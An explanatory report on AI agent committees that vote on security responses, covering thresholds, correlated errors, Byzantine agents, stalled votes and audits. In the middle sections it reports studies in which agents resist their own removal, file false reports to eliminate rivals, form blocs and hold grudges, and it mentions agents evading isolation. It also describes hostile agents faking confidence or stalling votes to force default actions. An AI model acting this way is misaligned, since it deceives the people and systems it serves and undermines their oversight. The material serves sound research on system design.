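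### How many votes should a response require?

A majority is only one possible threshold. Requiring fewer votes reduces misses and increases false alarms, while requiring more does the opposite. The best number depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Li and Hai combine these in one number, κ (kappa), the cost-weighted odds. For threat response it becomes:

κ = (probability of a harmless case × cost of a false alarm) / (probability of an attack × cost of a miss)

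In the server example, harmless alerts are nine times as common as attacks, so κ is 9 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is nine times as bad, κ is 1. The higher κ is, the stricter the threshold should be.

The threshold should be the smallest number of votes that occurs at least κ times as often in attacks as in harmless cases. Among seven independent agents, exactly three vote to act in 2.9% of attacks and 2.3% of harmless cases, a ratio of 1.25. Exactly four do so in 11.5% of attacks and 0.26% of harmless cases, a ratio of about 45. If κ = 9, the threshold is therefore four votes.

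Four would remain the best threshold for independent agents unless one kind of error were much worse than the other. Three would be better only if a miss were more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm, and five only if a false alarm were more than about five times as bad as a miss.

Correlation changes this considerably, because each additional vote adds less information. The table shows the expected mistakes for every threshold. The correlated columns again use ρ = 0.6.

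| Votes required, out of seven | Misses if independent | False alarms if independent | Misses if correlated | False alarms if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 470 | 2 | 279 |
| 2 | 0 | 135 | 6 | 152 |
| 3 | 0 | 23 | 10 | 91 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 55 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 23 | 31 |
| 6 | 42 | 0 | 33 | 16 |
| 7 | 79 | 0 | 50 | 6 |

If both mistakes were equally harmful, the correlated committee should require six votes instead of four. That would reduce its mistakes from 70 to 49 per 1,000 alerts, although it would miss a third of the attacks. If a miss did 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, as it might with fast-spreading ransomware, κ would be 0.45 and two votes would be enough, but a designer who assumed independence would require three.

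At the other extreme, suppose a false alarm does ten times as much harm as a miss, so that κ is 90. A unanimous vote of all seven agents is only about 76 times as common in attacks as in harmless cases, so even that would not justify acting. This could apply to a very disruptive response, such as shutting down a network segment that a hospital depends on. Wrongly ending one user's session does much less harm, so a committee could reasonably do it on fewer votes. It therefore makes sense to set a separate threshold for each response.

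Li and Hai tested how much this kind of choice improves decisions. They estimated the models' error rates and correlations on half of their items, chose thresholds for values of κ from 0.25 to 4, and measured the results on the other half. Their loss combines the two error rates, with false approvals multiplied by κ, and they report it multiplied by 100:

- Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25.
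- Choosing the threshold by cost, while assuming that the agents were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50.
- Taking correlation into account as well reduced it to 50.77.

The total reduction was about 16%. Roughly four-fifths of it came from choosing the threshold by cost and one-fifth from modelling correlation, even though the two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases. An organisation that uses a simple majority may therefore do best to start by estimating the costs of false alarms and misses.

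That division will not hold everywhere. In the server example where misses and false alarms are equally bad, a designer who assumes independence already chooses a majority threshold of four votes, so all of the improvement comes from recognising correlation. The example's κ of 9 is also outside the range that Li and Hai tested. Because most security alerts are harmless, their κ may often be this high, unless misses are much worse than false alarms.

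If the agents share more mistakes on harmless cases than on attacks, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence of an attack than a vote with one dissenter, because something harmless may have misled every agent. Li and Hai give an example of this with nine agents. The models they measured shared mistakes at almost the same rate on both kinds of item on average, but individual pairs of models showed larger differences. A committee whose agents share many more mistakes on harmless cases might do better to pass unanimous cases to a person than to treat them as the safest ones to automate.

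### Would more diverse models help?

Voting would be much more accurate if the agents' mistakes were less correlated. If ρ fell from 0.6 to 0.3 in the server example, a majority vote among an unlimited number of agents would miss about 6% of attacks and raise false alarms in about 1% of harmless cases. About 92% of its responses would be justified, compared with 66% at 0.6. However, it is difficult to find agents whose mistakes are that different.

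Choosing models from different companies does not seem to be enough to make their errors independent. In Kohli's study, errors had an average correlation of 0.39 between models from different families and about 0.44 within the same family. The three most similar pairs all came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.18 to 1.93 effective votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items. Manrique and colleagues likewise found that models of similar ability gave similar answers, whichever company made them.

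A better approach is to measure which models make different mistakes and choose those. Turkmen and colleagues do this by building a committee one model at a time, each time adding the model that contributes the most new information about the correct answer. They prove that choosing the most accurate models would be best if errors were independent. When errors are correlated, a weaker model can be more useful than a stronger one that repeats the others' mistakes.

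Turkmen and colleagues illustrate this with a medical question. Four models from different companies, with an average accuracy of 72%, got the majority answer right, while a group made up mostly of GPT models, averaging about 81%, got it wrong. A single chosen example is weak evidence, but they also report that their method consistently beat choosing the most accurate models on two question-answering tests and one test of film reviews. Kohli found further evidence that extra voters can reduce accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and six of the nine possible removals improved it.

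Giving copies of one model different roles would be cheaper than using different models, but there is little reason to expect a "cautious" copy and a "decisive" copy to vote independently. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) told small language models to judge answers as a strict reviewer, a lenient one or one of four other characters. When the models had to answer quickly, the accuracy of Phi-4, the most accurate model, varied by only 0.55 percentage points across the six roles, and that of another strong model by 0.08. These results do not directly show whether the roles changed which cases the models got wrong.

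Weighting the votes does not solve the problem either. Kohli gave more accurate judges more weight, which raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2% on the first test. Across four tests, no stable method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. Halving the correlation between judges would help more, giving nine judges the equivalent of 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2.

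Giving agents different evidence may be a more promising way to diversify their judgements than running them on different models, though these studies do not test this. The agent that reads the IT department's calendar can recognise the migration even if all seven agents run on the same model, but the other six may still outvote it.

### Does debate help?

Laddha and colleagues tested debate among small models judging whether answers to questions were correct. The models could see a reference answer, which makes the task easier than judging an unexplained alert. Three models gave independent verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning for up to five rounds. They could stop early if all three agreed; otherwise, the majority decided.

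Every debate was less accurate than its best participant working alone. The most accurate debate was between three copies of Qwen3-4B, which were right 87.0% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a single copy. The best debate between different models reached 84.5%, more than three points below its best participant. Laddha and colleagues think that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the participants too little to discuss, so a model that was originally right can switch to another's confident wrong verdict.

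Voting without debate barely improved accuracy in the same study. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. The difference, about 39 judgements out of 64,824, is smaller than the margin of error.

Reasoning alone can also make models more alike. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason step by step, the correlation between them rose from 0.39 to 0.46, their effective number of votes fell to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy dropped from 72.0% to 69.2%.

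Debate can do better than voting alone when the agents have to work out an answer. In Yang, Li and colleagues' *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a single small model reasoning step by step averaged 48.6% on three mathematics tests and one general-knowledge test. Sampling the model several times and taking the most common answer raised this to 53.2%, and debate followed by a vote raised it to 56.3%. The extra gain from debate came entirely from mathematics, while the general-knowledge score fell slightly. Investigating an intrusion partly resembles both tasks, so these results do not show whether security agents should debate.

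### Auditing the reasons instead of counting votes

Yang and colleagues' own method, AgentAuditor, is designed to find the right answer when only a minority of agents has it. It divides each agent's written reasoning into steps and arranges them in a tree, where agents that take the same steps share a branch. Wherever the reasoning diverges, another model compares the next few steps on each branch and chooses the better-supported branch. In the server example, six agents might write that the renamed files indicate encryption, while the seventh writes that the calendar lists a migration. The auditor would compare these two claims instead of counting six votes against one.

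AgentAuditor was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting across four multi-agent systems and the same four tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it recovered the correct answer in 65% of the cases where the majority was wrong but a minority was right. It also overturned about 3% of correct majorities. At these rates, auditing improves accuracy only if a correct minority occurs at least once for every 24 correct majorities.

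The improvement was smaller with stronger models. In one comparison on GSM8K, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with the weakest model and 0.4 to 0.7 points with the strongest. Mathematical steps are also relatively easy to check, whereas an auditor may be unable to verify that a calendar entry is genuine without access to the calendar.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can do little when every agent follows the same wrong reasoning. If none of the seven agents checks the calendar, no branch mentions a migration and the auditor has nothing to compare. It could catch the mistake only by looking for evidence that the committee had missed. A second committee reviewing the case would have the same problem if it used similar models and read the same logs.

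## What happens when voters are compromised, self-interested or cannot agree?

A committee can survive a few hostile or broken agents if enough of the others work properly. A committee of seven can tolerate two such agents, according to the classical theory of distributed computing. Groups of language-model agents have so far fallen short of this limit, mostly because they fail to reach a decision in time. The system then takes its default action, so anyone who can stall the vote can trigger that action.

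### Byzantine agents

Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if it may behave in any way, whether because it has malfunctioned, an intruder controls it or someone built it to do harm. The name comes from a thought experiment about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. A Byzantine agent can, for example, tell one agent that it votes to isolate a server and another that it votes to monitor it.

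Suppose N agents exchange messages directly and B of them are Byzantine. Anand and Pappas (2026) recount in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that a method that guarantees agreement among the honest agents exists if and only if N ≥ 3B + 1. With seven agents, agreement can be guaranteed only if at most two are Byzantine.

Because the two Byzantine agents might never answer, the committee of seven must be able to decide on five votes. Any two groups of five share at least three members, at most two of whom are Byzantine. Two conflicting decisions would therefore need at least one honest agent to vote for both, which an honest agent does not do. A committee of six would have to decide on four votes, and two groups of four might share only the two Byzantine agents. One part of the system could then decide to take the server offline while another decided to keep it up.

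If a trusted program collects all the votes, as in the server example, no agent can send different votes to different places. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) notes that schemes for combining language models' answers normally assume such a coordinator, or well-behaved participants. But a trusted coordinator still counts hostile votes. Take the seven independent agents from the earlier example, with a threshold of four:

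- If two of them always vote to act, false alarms rise from 2 to about 73 in 900 harmless cases, because only two of the other five need to be mistaken.
- If two of them never vote to act, the committee misses about 26 attacks in 100 instead of 3. A single working agent would miss only 20.

Raising the threshold to five would cut false alarms from 73 to about 8 but increase misses from 26 to about 67. A higher threshold makes it harder for hostile voters to cause false alarms but easier for them to cause misses, and lowering it does the opposite.

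### Agreement on a wrong answer

Honest voters can agree and still be wrong. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) describe several AI validators that review a request to give a service account more power over a live system. Every validator follows the voting procedure and answers in time, and enough of them approve the request, but the change breaches a boundary meant to keep two parts of the system apart. Similarly, seven honest agents could vote unanimously, and wrongly, to isolate the server during the migration, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

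He and Yu therefore add two allowances to the classical theory. One, e, is the number of honest agents that may endorse the same wrong action. The other, u, is the number of honest agents whose votes may be unusable because they abstain, run out of time or return something malformed. A threshold of q votes then has to meet three conditions:

- q > B + e, so that a wrong response cannot pass
- 2q − N > B, so that two conflicting responses cannot both pass
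- q ≤ N − B − u, so that a right response can pass

With seven agents, two of them Byzantine, the second condition requires at least five votes and the third allows at most 5 − u. The threshold must therefore be five and u must be zero, so one honest agent that times out can block a justified response. Requiring a usable vote from every honest agent is demanding, given that 4 of the 18 trials in *PocketAgents* ended without a valid form. To tolerate two Byzantine agents and one unusable vote, a committee would need nine agents and a threshold of six.

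The number of Byzantine agents may not stay fixed either. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the share of compromised agents can grow as an attack spreads from one agent to the next. Agents that run on the same model may well all be vulnerable to the same attack. Isolation can also fail, as in the Hugging Face incident, where supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate.

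### How far language models fall short

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one. In every round, each agent sent the others a number and a reason, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run succeeded only if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another.

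Even with no Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of runs succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four agents succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Warning the agents that some of them might be hostile lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues added hostile agents to a group of eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B. One hostile agent made the success rate collapse, although a group of nine should be able to tolerate two. The groups usually failed because they ran out of time, and rarely because they settled on a bad number.

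Anand and Pappas found similar failures with 15 honest agents on an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. A group that size should be able to tolerate seven hostile agents. In one set of ten trials per condition, the honest agents ended on the same number in 70% of trials with no hostile agents, 10% with two and 30% with four. With six hostile agents, every trial failed, whether it lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

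A classical algorithm fixed most of this. Before each honest agent saw the others' numbers, a program removed as many of the highest and as many of the lowest as there were hostile agents. With this filter, every trial in that set with two or four hostile agents succeeded. The filter also worked when it removed six numbers from each end but there were only zero, two or four hostile agents, so a designer may need to know only an upper limit on the number of hostile agents. However, the hostile agents in these trials proposed extreme numbers, which are what the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an agent proposing numbers within the honest range could evade it.

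The median rule gives a committee similar protection. If two of seven agents are hostile, they cannot shut down the network segment unless at least two honest agents also vote to do so. They can still shift the result. If three honest agents vote to monitor, one to end the session and one to isolate the server, two hostile votes for a shutdown would move the median from monitoring to ending the session. This protection is limited to responses that form a scale, since otherwise there is no highest or lowest vote to discard.

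In both experiments the agents had to influence one another until they agreed, whereas software can count seven ballots in one pass. The results are therefore stronger evidence against committees that debate until they agree than against voting. Such debates can end too soon as well as too late. In 1,913 of the 2,677 records of flawed group decisions in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents converged without checking the answer, and in 834 the group switched or split between answers. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example in which the majority answer changed between rounds, so the result depended on when the debate ended.

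More capable models can also be misled by hostile agents. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) put four agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a group with three hostile agents and gave them competition mathematics problems. The four were right every time on their own. The hostile agents gave bad answers and claimed complete confidence in them. When the group weighted answers by the confidence each sender claimed, the honest agents' accuracy fell to 10%. Their accuracy was 93% when each agent scored the others' answers itself and discarded the worst.

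An unweighted majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time, because four of the seven were correct. Discussion can still help, as it did in some of the tests with weaker models, but a committee should not let an agent set the weight of its own vote.

### Votes to remove an agent

When the detected threat is a misbehaving agent, the committee may have to vote on one of its own members. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studied such votes in a simulated fishery. Five agents shared the fish, wrote rules as short programs, previewed each rule's effects and decided by majority. Some rules removed an agent permanently.

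To find out what drove the votes, Rehm showed the same removal rule to eight models from four companies at three levels of scarcity. Agents accepted their own removal 4% of the time when fish were plentiful, 8% when there were barely enough and 34% when the fishery could not feed everyone. Adding a single sentence changed acceptance much more than scarcity did. Under the worst scarcity, a sentence about duty to the community raised acceptance to 91%, while one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Across all levels of scarcity, the sentence about self-interest also increased support for removing another agent by 13 percentage points.

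The form of the ballot also had a large effect. Agents approved a removal about 8% of the time when the preview showed a named agent leaving at once, and 55% when the same rule would remove an agent in a later round. The delay seems to matter more than the name, since immediate removals still passed only 15% of the time when the preview gave no name. Most voters described the delayed removal in their own words, so they had not overlooked it.

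Telling voters that a removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning reduced support for removing another agent by 28 points. Telling them that the agent would not survive reduced it by only 10. Many of the voters may have been applying the instructions correctly, because the rule on the ballot met none of the three requirements.

A fishery differs greatly from a security team, and security agents may have no comparable stake in staying connected. Still, the size of these effects suggests that writing the ballot gives someone almost as much power as counting the votes. An operator could set the wording in advance and keep it with the record of the votes.

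It also makes sense to bar an agent from voting on its own removal. One model Rehm tested, Qwen 3.5 122B, approved its own proposals 85% of the time when the preview named another agent and 3% when it named the agent that wrote the proposal. But excluding the accused agent leaves six voters, who can tie and, if they exchange votes directly, can tolerate only one Byzantine agent instead of two. Falsely accusing an honest member would therefore weaken the committee even before it voted.

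Agents can take sides even when they have nothing to gain. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of 9 to 25 agents vote one another out, with each removal requiring about two-thirds of the votes. When labels showed each agent's model family, the agents formed blocs by family. They also formed blocs around false labels and labels that were only colours, but not when there were no labels. In groups of 12, true labels lowered the rate of successful games by 39%.

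A committee that mixes models to make their errors less alike could lose some of that benefit if the agents vote in blocs. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the models' identities from the agents while letting the coordinating program keep them for audits.

Earlier treatment can also influence agents. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), another group excluded, blamed and robbed agents for five rounds. The mistreated agents then had to divide ten points between one of the culprits and an uninvolved member of the same group. Agents on 14 of 15 models gave the culprit almost nothing. An agent that returned to a committee after a wrongful removal might similarly hold it against its accusers, unless the operator cleared its memory.

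### False accusations

If a system acts on accusations, a self-interested agent may be able to remove a rival without a vote. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that competed in marketing, chatbot services and fishing, and could report one another for breaking rules. Half were "bad" agents, which the researchers had either prompted to behave badly or trained on harmful advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the simulations.

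The simplest policy removed an agent after a single report against it. The trained bad agents filed many false reports in marketing and chatbot services, where removing any rival helped them, and the policy removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In fishing, where other agents' overfishing hurt them directly, their reports were mostly accurate.

Ye and Steinhardt compared five policies. The table gives each policy's score against the trained bad agents. Random removal would score 1, and a higher score means the policy is better at removing bad agents while sparing good ones.

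| Policy | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove any agent that someone reports | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Have a small model check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove the reporter if the report is false | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weigh reports by the reporter's record, then check | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| As above, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

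Checking helped in every setting, including those with agents prompted to behave badly. Removing false reporters sometimes worked very well, but it did worse than chance in the chatbot simulation. Removal punished an honest mistake as severely as a deliberate lie, and the checking model could also be wrong.

The last policy calculates each agent's reputation as:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

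Here v is the number of an agent's reports that the checker accepted, f is the number it rejected, and k sets how heavily rejections count. If k is 3, a new agent's reputation starts at 0.67, then falls to 0.33 after one false report and to 0.17 after two. The system checks an accused agent only when the reputations of its accusers add up to at least 0.67. One new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but if the accusers have each made one false report, two are needed. This policy came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent, though no policy was best in all of them.

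A security committee would probably have a far smaller share of hostile members than these populations, in which half the members were hostile. It would also receive fewer reports, so reputations would take longer to become informative, but checking an accusation before acting on it is useful from the first report.

### When time runs out

Groups of agents often fail by stalling, so the default action may take effect in many cases. In *DPBench* (2026), five agents had to take shared resources at the same moment without talking. They deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tended to wait when they should have acted. Three rounds of discussion beforehand cut a 90% deadlock rate to zero, so discussion can prevent a stalemate, although it can also prolong one.

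Software can at least guarantee that the voting ends. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes two models that discuss a diagnosis for a limited number of rounds and return "unknown" if they still disagree. A doctor can follow up an "unknown", but a fully automated committee still has to choose a response, even if it chooses to do nothing.

| Default action | If the alert is an attack | If the alert is harmless | How a hostile party could exploit it |
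|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the response | Stops the attack, if the response is suitable | Cuts off a harmless user or machine | Trigger an alert about a victim, then stall the vote |
| Do nothing | Lets the attack continue | Causes no disruption | Attack, then stall the vote |
| Apply a temporary hold | Slows or pauses the attack | Causes a short disruption | Trigger holds repeatedly, or wait for the hold to end |

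A few agents can be enough to stall a committee. If any decision needs five of seven votes, three silent agents can block it, and if it needs six votes, two silent agents can. Someone who controls no agents might also stall the committee by raising more alerts than it can handle before its deadlines.

Suppose votes stall at random on 100 of the 1,000 alerts in the earlier example. Acting on all 100 by default would cause 90 false alarms, while doing nothing would miss 10 attacks. Acting would be better only if a missed attack did more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

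A stalled vote may itself be a sign of an attack. If 100 of 1,000 alerts were real attacks, intruders could stall half the votes on those, and 5% of the votes on the 900 harmless alerts stalled by accident, 50 of the 95 stalled votes would be about real attacks. Cutting off the target whenever a vote stalled would then be slightly better than doing nothing, even if cutting off a harmless target were as harmful as ignoring an attack. But intruders who learned of this rule could stall votes about harmless targets to make the committee cut those targets off.

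A temporary hold limits the gain from either tactic. In the server example, software could stop all changes to files for ten minutes while the committee votes again. Ransomware could not encrypt anything more during that time, and a migration would finish ten minutes late. The hold would do little against an intruder copying files instead of changing them, so the type of hold has to match the suspected attack.

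A hold also needs a limit on renewals, because an attacker who can renew it indefinitely can cause a shutdown that no committee approved. When the limit is reached, the software must return to the original choice, unless a person has taken over the case. The extra minutes are therefore most useful if something new arrives in that time, such as a reply from the IT department or replacements for the agents that failed to vote.

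## How are wrong responses noticed and undone?

People usually notice a wrong response when someone it has cut off complains, or when a service stops working. Undoing it can take a single command, such as one that reconnects a server, but this does not restore the work people lost in the meantime. Organisations also do not always reverse mistakes they have recognised. In 2026 the messaging platform Discord kept accounts banned after its own staff had cleared them.

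### Why false alarms stay hidden

Missed attacks tend to become obvious. If the committee leaves the ransomware alone, staff soon find files they cannot open and a demand for payment. False alarms are harder to recognise because no one sees what would have happened without the response. If the committee ends the session that is renaming the files, the renaming stops whether the session belonged to an attacker or to the IT department. An operator who judges responses by whether the suspicious activity stopped would count every false alarm as a success.

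Some evidence may survive. Files that changed before the session ended are still on the server, and someone can open one to check whether it is encrypted. But this works only if the suspected threat has already done something. If the committee suspends an account because it seems likely to send fraudulent messages, there are no messages to examine.

Hidden false alarms can also lead an operator to adjust the committee in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, seven agents with correlated errors miss 15 attacks and raise 55 false alarms per 1,000 alerts when four votes trigger a response. If staff discover every miss but only one false alarm in ten, they will count 15 misses and five or six false alarms. They might lower the threshold to three votes, which would prevent five misses but cause 36 more false alarms, most of which they would not discover.

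Automatic checks on the outcome work better for repairs than for threat responses. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes AI agents that repair network faults at a major cloud provider. After each repair, one agent tests the device, watches it for a set period and reverses the change if the tests fail. An isolated server is supposed to be unreachable, so a similar test could not distinguish a justified isolation from a false alarm. Reversing the response whenever service got worse could reconnect an infected server.

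Malik reports that the agents acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases and that none of these mistakes visibly affected customers. These figures come from the system's operator, and Malik does not give the number of incidents or explain how engineers decided that an action had been unnecessary. The system is in production and requires several independent runs of a model to agree on critical decisions, so it is the most similar deployed system to a voting committee in the evidence so far. However, it deals with faults instead of attackers, and Malik does not give the voting rule.

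### Discord's wrongful bans

Discord's software compares uploaded images with known harmful material, and staff review the matches. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes the company's explanation of the error. The software should have paused an account's uploads during the review, but from May 2026 a bug made it ban the account instead. The same bug stopped the software from lifting the ban after staff cleared the account.

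LevelUp's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* (2026) reported that the bug bypassed human review, but according to Discord, staff reviewed the images and found them harmless. The bans came before their decision and continued after it. Adding more reviewers would therefore not have helped.

The bug affected about 8,200 accounts. Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, counted roughly 8,000 since May and another 200 over the weekend of 4–5 July, while the company's support team put the first figure at 8,200. The bug ran for five to nine weeks, depending on when in May it began, before Discord acknowledged it on 7 July. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) lists that day as the date of the incident.

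Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) traces the controversy to one user's public post, which claimed that Discord was permanently banning people for images of square grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. A surge in bans probably did not prompt the complaints, because there were about 100 bans a day that weekend, compared with about 125 to 240 a day earlier if those bans were spread evenly.

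The mistake may have become easier to recognise. According to Vishnevskiy, the weekend's bans followed grid-like images, while the earlier ones followed "other benign images". People who were all banned after posting a chessboard can work out that they share a problem, whereas someone banned over an ordinary photograph is more likely to see a single unexplained error. If so, complaints are a good way to expose mistakes with an obvious pattern but a poor way to expose scattered ones.

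General statistics would not have revealed the fault either, because the bug banned only about one in 25,000 of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users. But the company presumably had records of which accounts its staff had cleared and which were banned. No account should have been in both groups, so a program that compared them every day could have found the bug soon after it appeared.

PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) describes perceptual hashing, a technique that may explain the false matches. It typically turns an image grey, shrinks it, divides it into squares and records how bright each square is compared with its neighbours. Two unrelated grids might look alike after this, although the suggestion that Discord uses the technique came from a Reddit user, not the company. The same image always gives the same result, so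 running the check again would only repeat a mistake. A committee that votes again on the same log can also repeat its mistake, though it is less certain to.

### Audits and trial runs

In a random audit, a person investigates a sample of past decisions whether or not anyone has complained about them. If a share s of the decisions is wrong, the probability of finding at least one mistake in n audits is:

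1 − (1 − s)^n

The committee with correlated errors responds to 140 of 1,000 alerts, and 55 of those responses (39%) are false alarms. Auditing six responses gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false alarm. Only 15 of the 860 alerts that the committee ignores are misses, so auditors would need to check about 170 of them to have the same chance of finding one. For a bug that affects one response in 100, they would need to check about 300 responses.

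These figures hold only if the auditor can recognise a mistake. An auditor who reads only the log that misled the agents may well agree with them, so the audit should include evidence the committee did not have, such as a call to the IT department. It should also cover what the software did after the decision, because an audit of whether Discord's reviewers had judged the images correctly would have found nothing wrong.

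An operator could directly observe what happens without a response by withholding it in a few randomly chosen cases. Withholding 5% of the 140 responses would leave seven cases alone, about four of them real attacks. This might be acceptable for accounts suspected of sending advertising, but few companies would let about four ransomware attacks run to learn that the other cases were harmless.

A trial run gives similar information before the committee has any power. The agents vote on real alerts, and software records the response they choose without carrying it out. Because no response interferes, the operator can see how each harmless case turns out. *SENTINEL-RL* keeps its decision-making model in a separate service, partly so that engineers can run an experimental version alongside the active one. Malik's system has an advisory level, at which agents suggest actions and people carry them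 out. The agents gain more authority only after performing well for a minimum period on several measures, including how often they act unnecessarily and how often people override them.

Trial runs reveal less about real attacks, because staff will normally step in before an attack ends. They also don't test the software that carries out the response. Discord's bug was in the step that turned a match into a restriction, so a trial run could have shown the matching and the review working while missing the fault that banned 8,200 people. An operator can test that step separately by flagging a dummy account, clearing it and checking that the account works again.

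### Limits on the number of responses

Malik's system limits how often agents can act and how many devices they can affect at once. If the 1,000 alerts in the example arrive over one day, the committee responds about six times an hour on average, so it would rarely reach a limit of 15 an hour. If a faulty software update made 400 machines look infected within an hour, the system would isolate only 15 of them and leave the other 385 connected while someone investigated.

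The same limit would leave 385 machines exposed if the infection were real. An attacker could also trigger harmless-looking alerts to use up the hour's responses before the actual attack. Setting a separate limit for each type of response reduces both problems. An operator might let the software end dozens of sessions an hour but isolate only a few servers, and have it page someone whenever it reaches a limit.

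Limits are effective against sudden errors but do little against slow ones. Discord's bug banned only five to ten accounts an hour across the whole platform, so a limit low enough to stop it would presumably have prevented many justified restrictions too.

Malik also describes automatic circuit breakers. If agents fail too often on one type of incident, the system reduces their authority for that type. If failures rise across all types, all the agents can go back to only giving advice. This depends on someone recording the failures. If staff hear about only one false alarm in ten, a committee whose responses are wrong 39% of the time will appear to be wrong about 4% of the time, and the circuit breaker may never trip.

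### Restoring the system and repairing the harm

Rollback means restoring the state that existed before a response. A system can prepare for it by taking a snapshot, a saved copy of that state. Malik's system saves a device's configuration before changing it and can restore all of it in one step.

Snapshots work better for undoing changes to settings than changes to files. If a response replaces a server's contents at noon and someone restores a snapshot three hours later, anything staff saved on the server in between is lost. The snapshot may also contain the attacker's software if the intrusion began before noon. Isolating a server requires no copy of its files, but the response software needs a record of exactly which connections it closed and which passwords it cancelled so that it can reverse each change.

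Sometimes there is no earlier state worth returning to. If the committee interrupts a migration halfway, some files are in the old system and some are in the new one. Restarting the session does not fix this, so the IT department has to take a compensating action, a new step that offsets the harm instead of erasing it. In this case, the department would find out which files had moved and move the rest.

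| Response | Restoring the system | What may still need repair |
|---|---|---|
| End a session | Let the user log in again | Unsaved work, a half-finished migration |
| Isolate a server | Reconnect it | Orders and messages that failed to arrive |
| Suspend an account | Reopen it | Missed messages and deadlines, damage to the owner's reputation |
| Stop an agent | Restart it with its old permissions | Lost working memory, tasks that others took over or dropped |

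Reputation may be the hardest of these to repair. Gamereactor's *Discord unbans around 200 users affected by a bug* reports a belief that Discord's software had mistaken the grids for images of child sexual abuse. The company referred only to "known harmful material". Friends who noticed a ban and heard that explanation might still suspect the user after the account was restored. A public correction or a notice to the user's contacts could help, but it could also alert people who had not known about the ban.

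After its child-safety filters apparently caused an earlier wave of false bans, Discord offered the affected users three months of Nitro, its paid service, according to TechIssuesToday's *Discord apologizes for mass bans, offers Nitro as compensation*. Uniform compensation like this is easy to give to thousands of people, but someone who lost contact with customers gets no more than someone who missed a weekend of games.

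Even the technical part of the repair can be incomplete. Discord said in July that it had unbanned everyone affected. But Windows Central noted that other users had added a correction to the company's post disputing this, and LevelUp found commenters who said they were still locked out. Those people may have lost their accounts for other reasons, so this is weak evidence that Discord overlooked anyone. An operator with a list of every affected account could settle the matter by checking each one.

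Whoever reverses a response to a false alarm should also correct the committee's case file. If the migration stays on file as a confirmed attack, agents that consult past cases may treat the same IT account as suspicious next time.

An operator who can undo a mistake with one click may tolerate more mistakes, because the interruption mostly harms the people it cuts off rather than the operator.

### Responses that expire or build up in stages

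A response can be set to expire unless the committee renews it. For example, the software could isolate a server for two hours, then reconnect it unless someone has given a reason to continue. A false alarm that no one complains about would then last two hours instead of indefinitely. If Discord's bans had expired after a day, most of the people affected would have lost access for a day instead of up to nine weeks, provided the bug had not also disabled the expiry.

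When a response expires unless software renews it, a fault in that software lets attackers back in, whereas a fault in software that has to lift a response leaves harmless people locked out. Letting attackers back in may be the worse failure when the threat is ransomware, but locking out harmless people may be worse for a platform that bans thousands of people a month.

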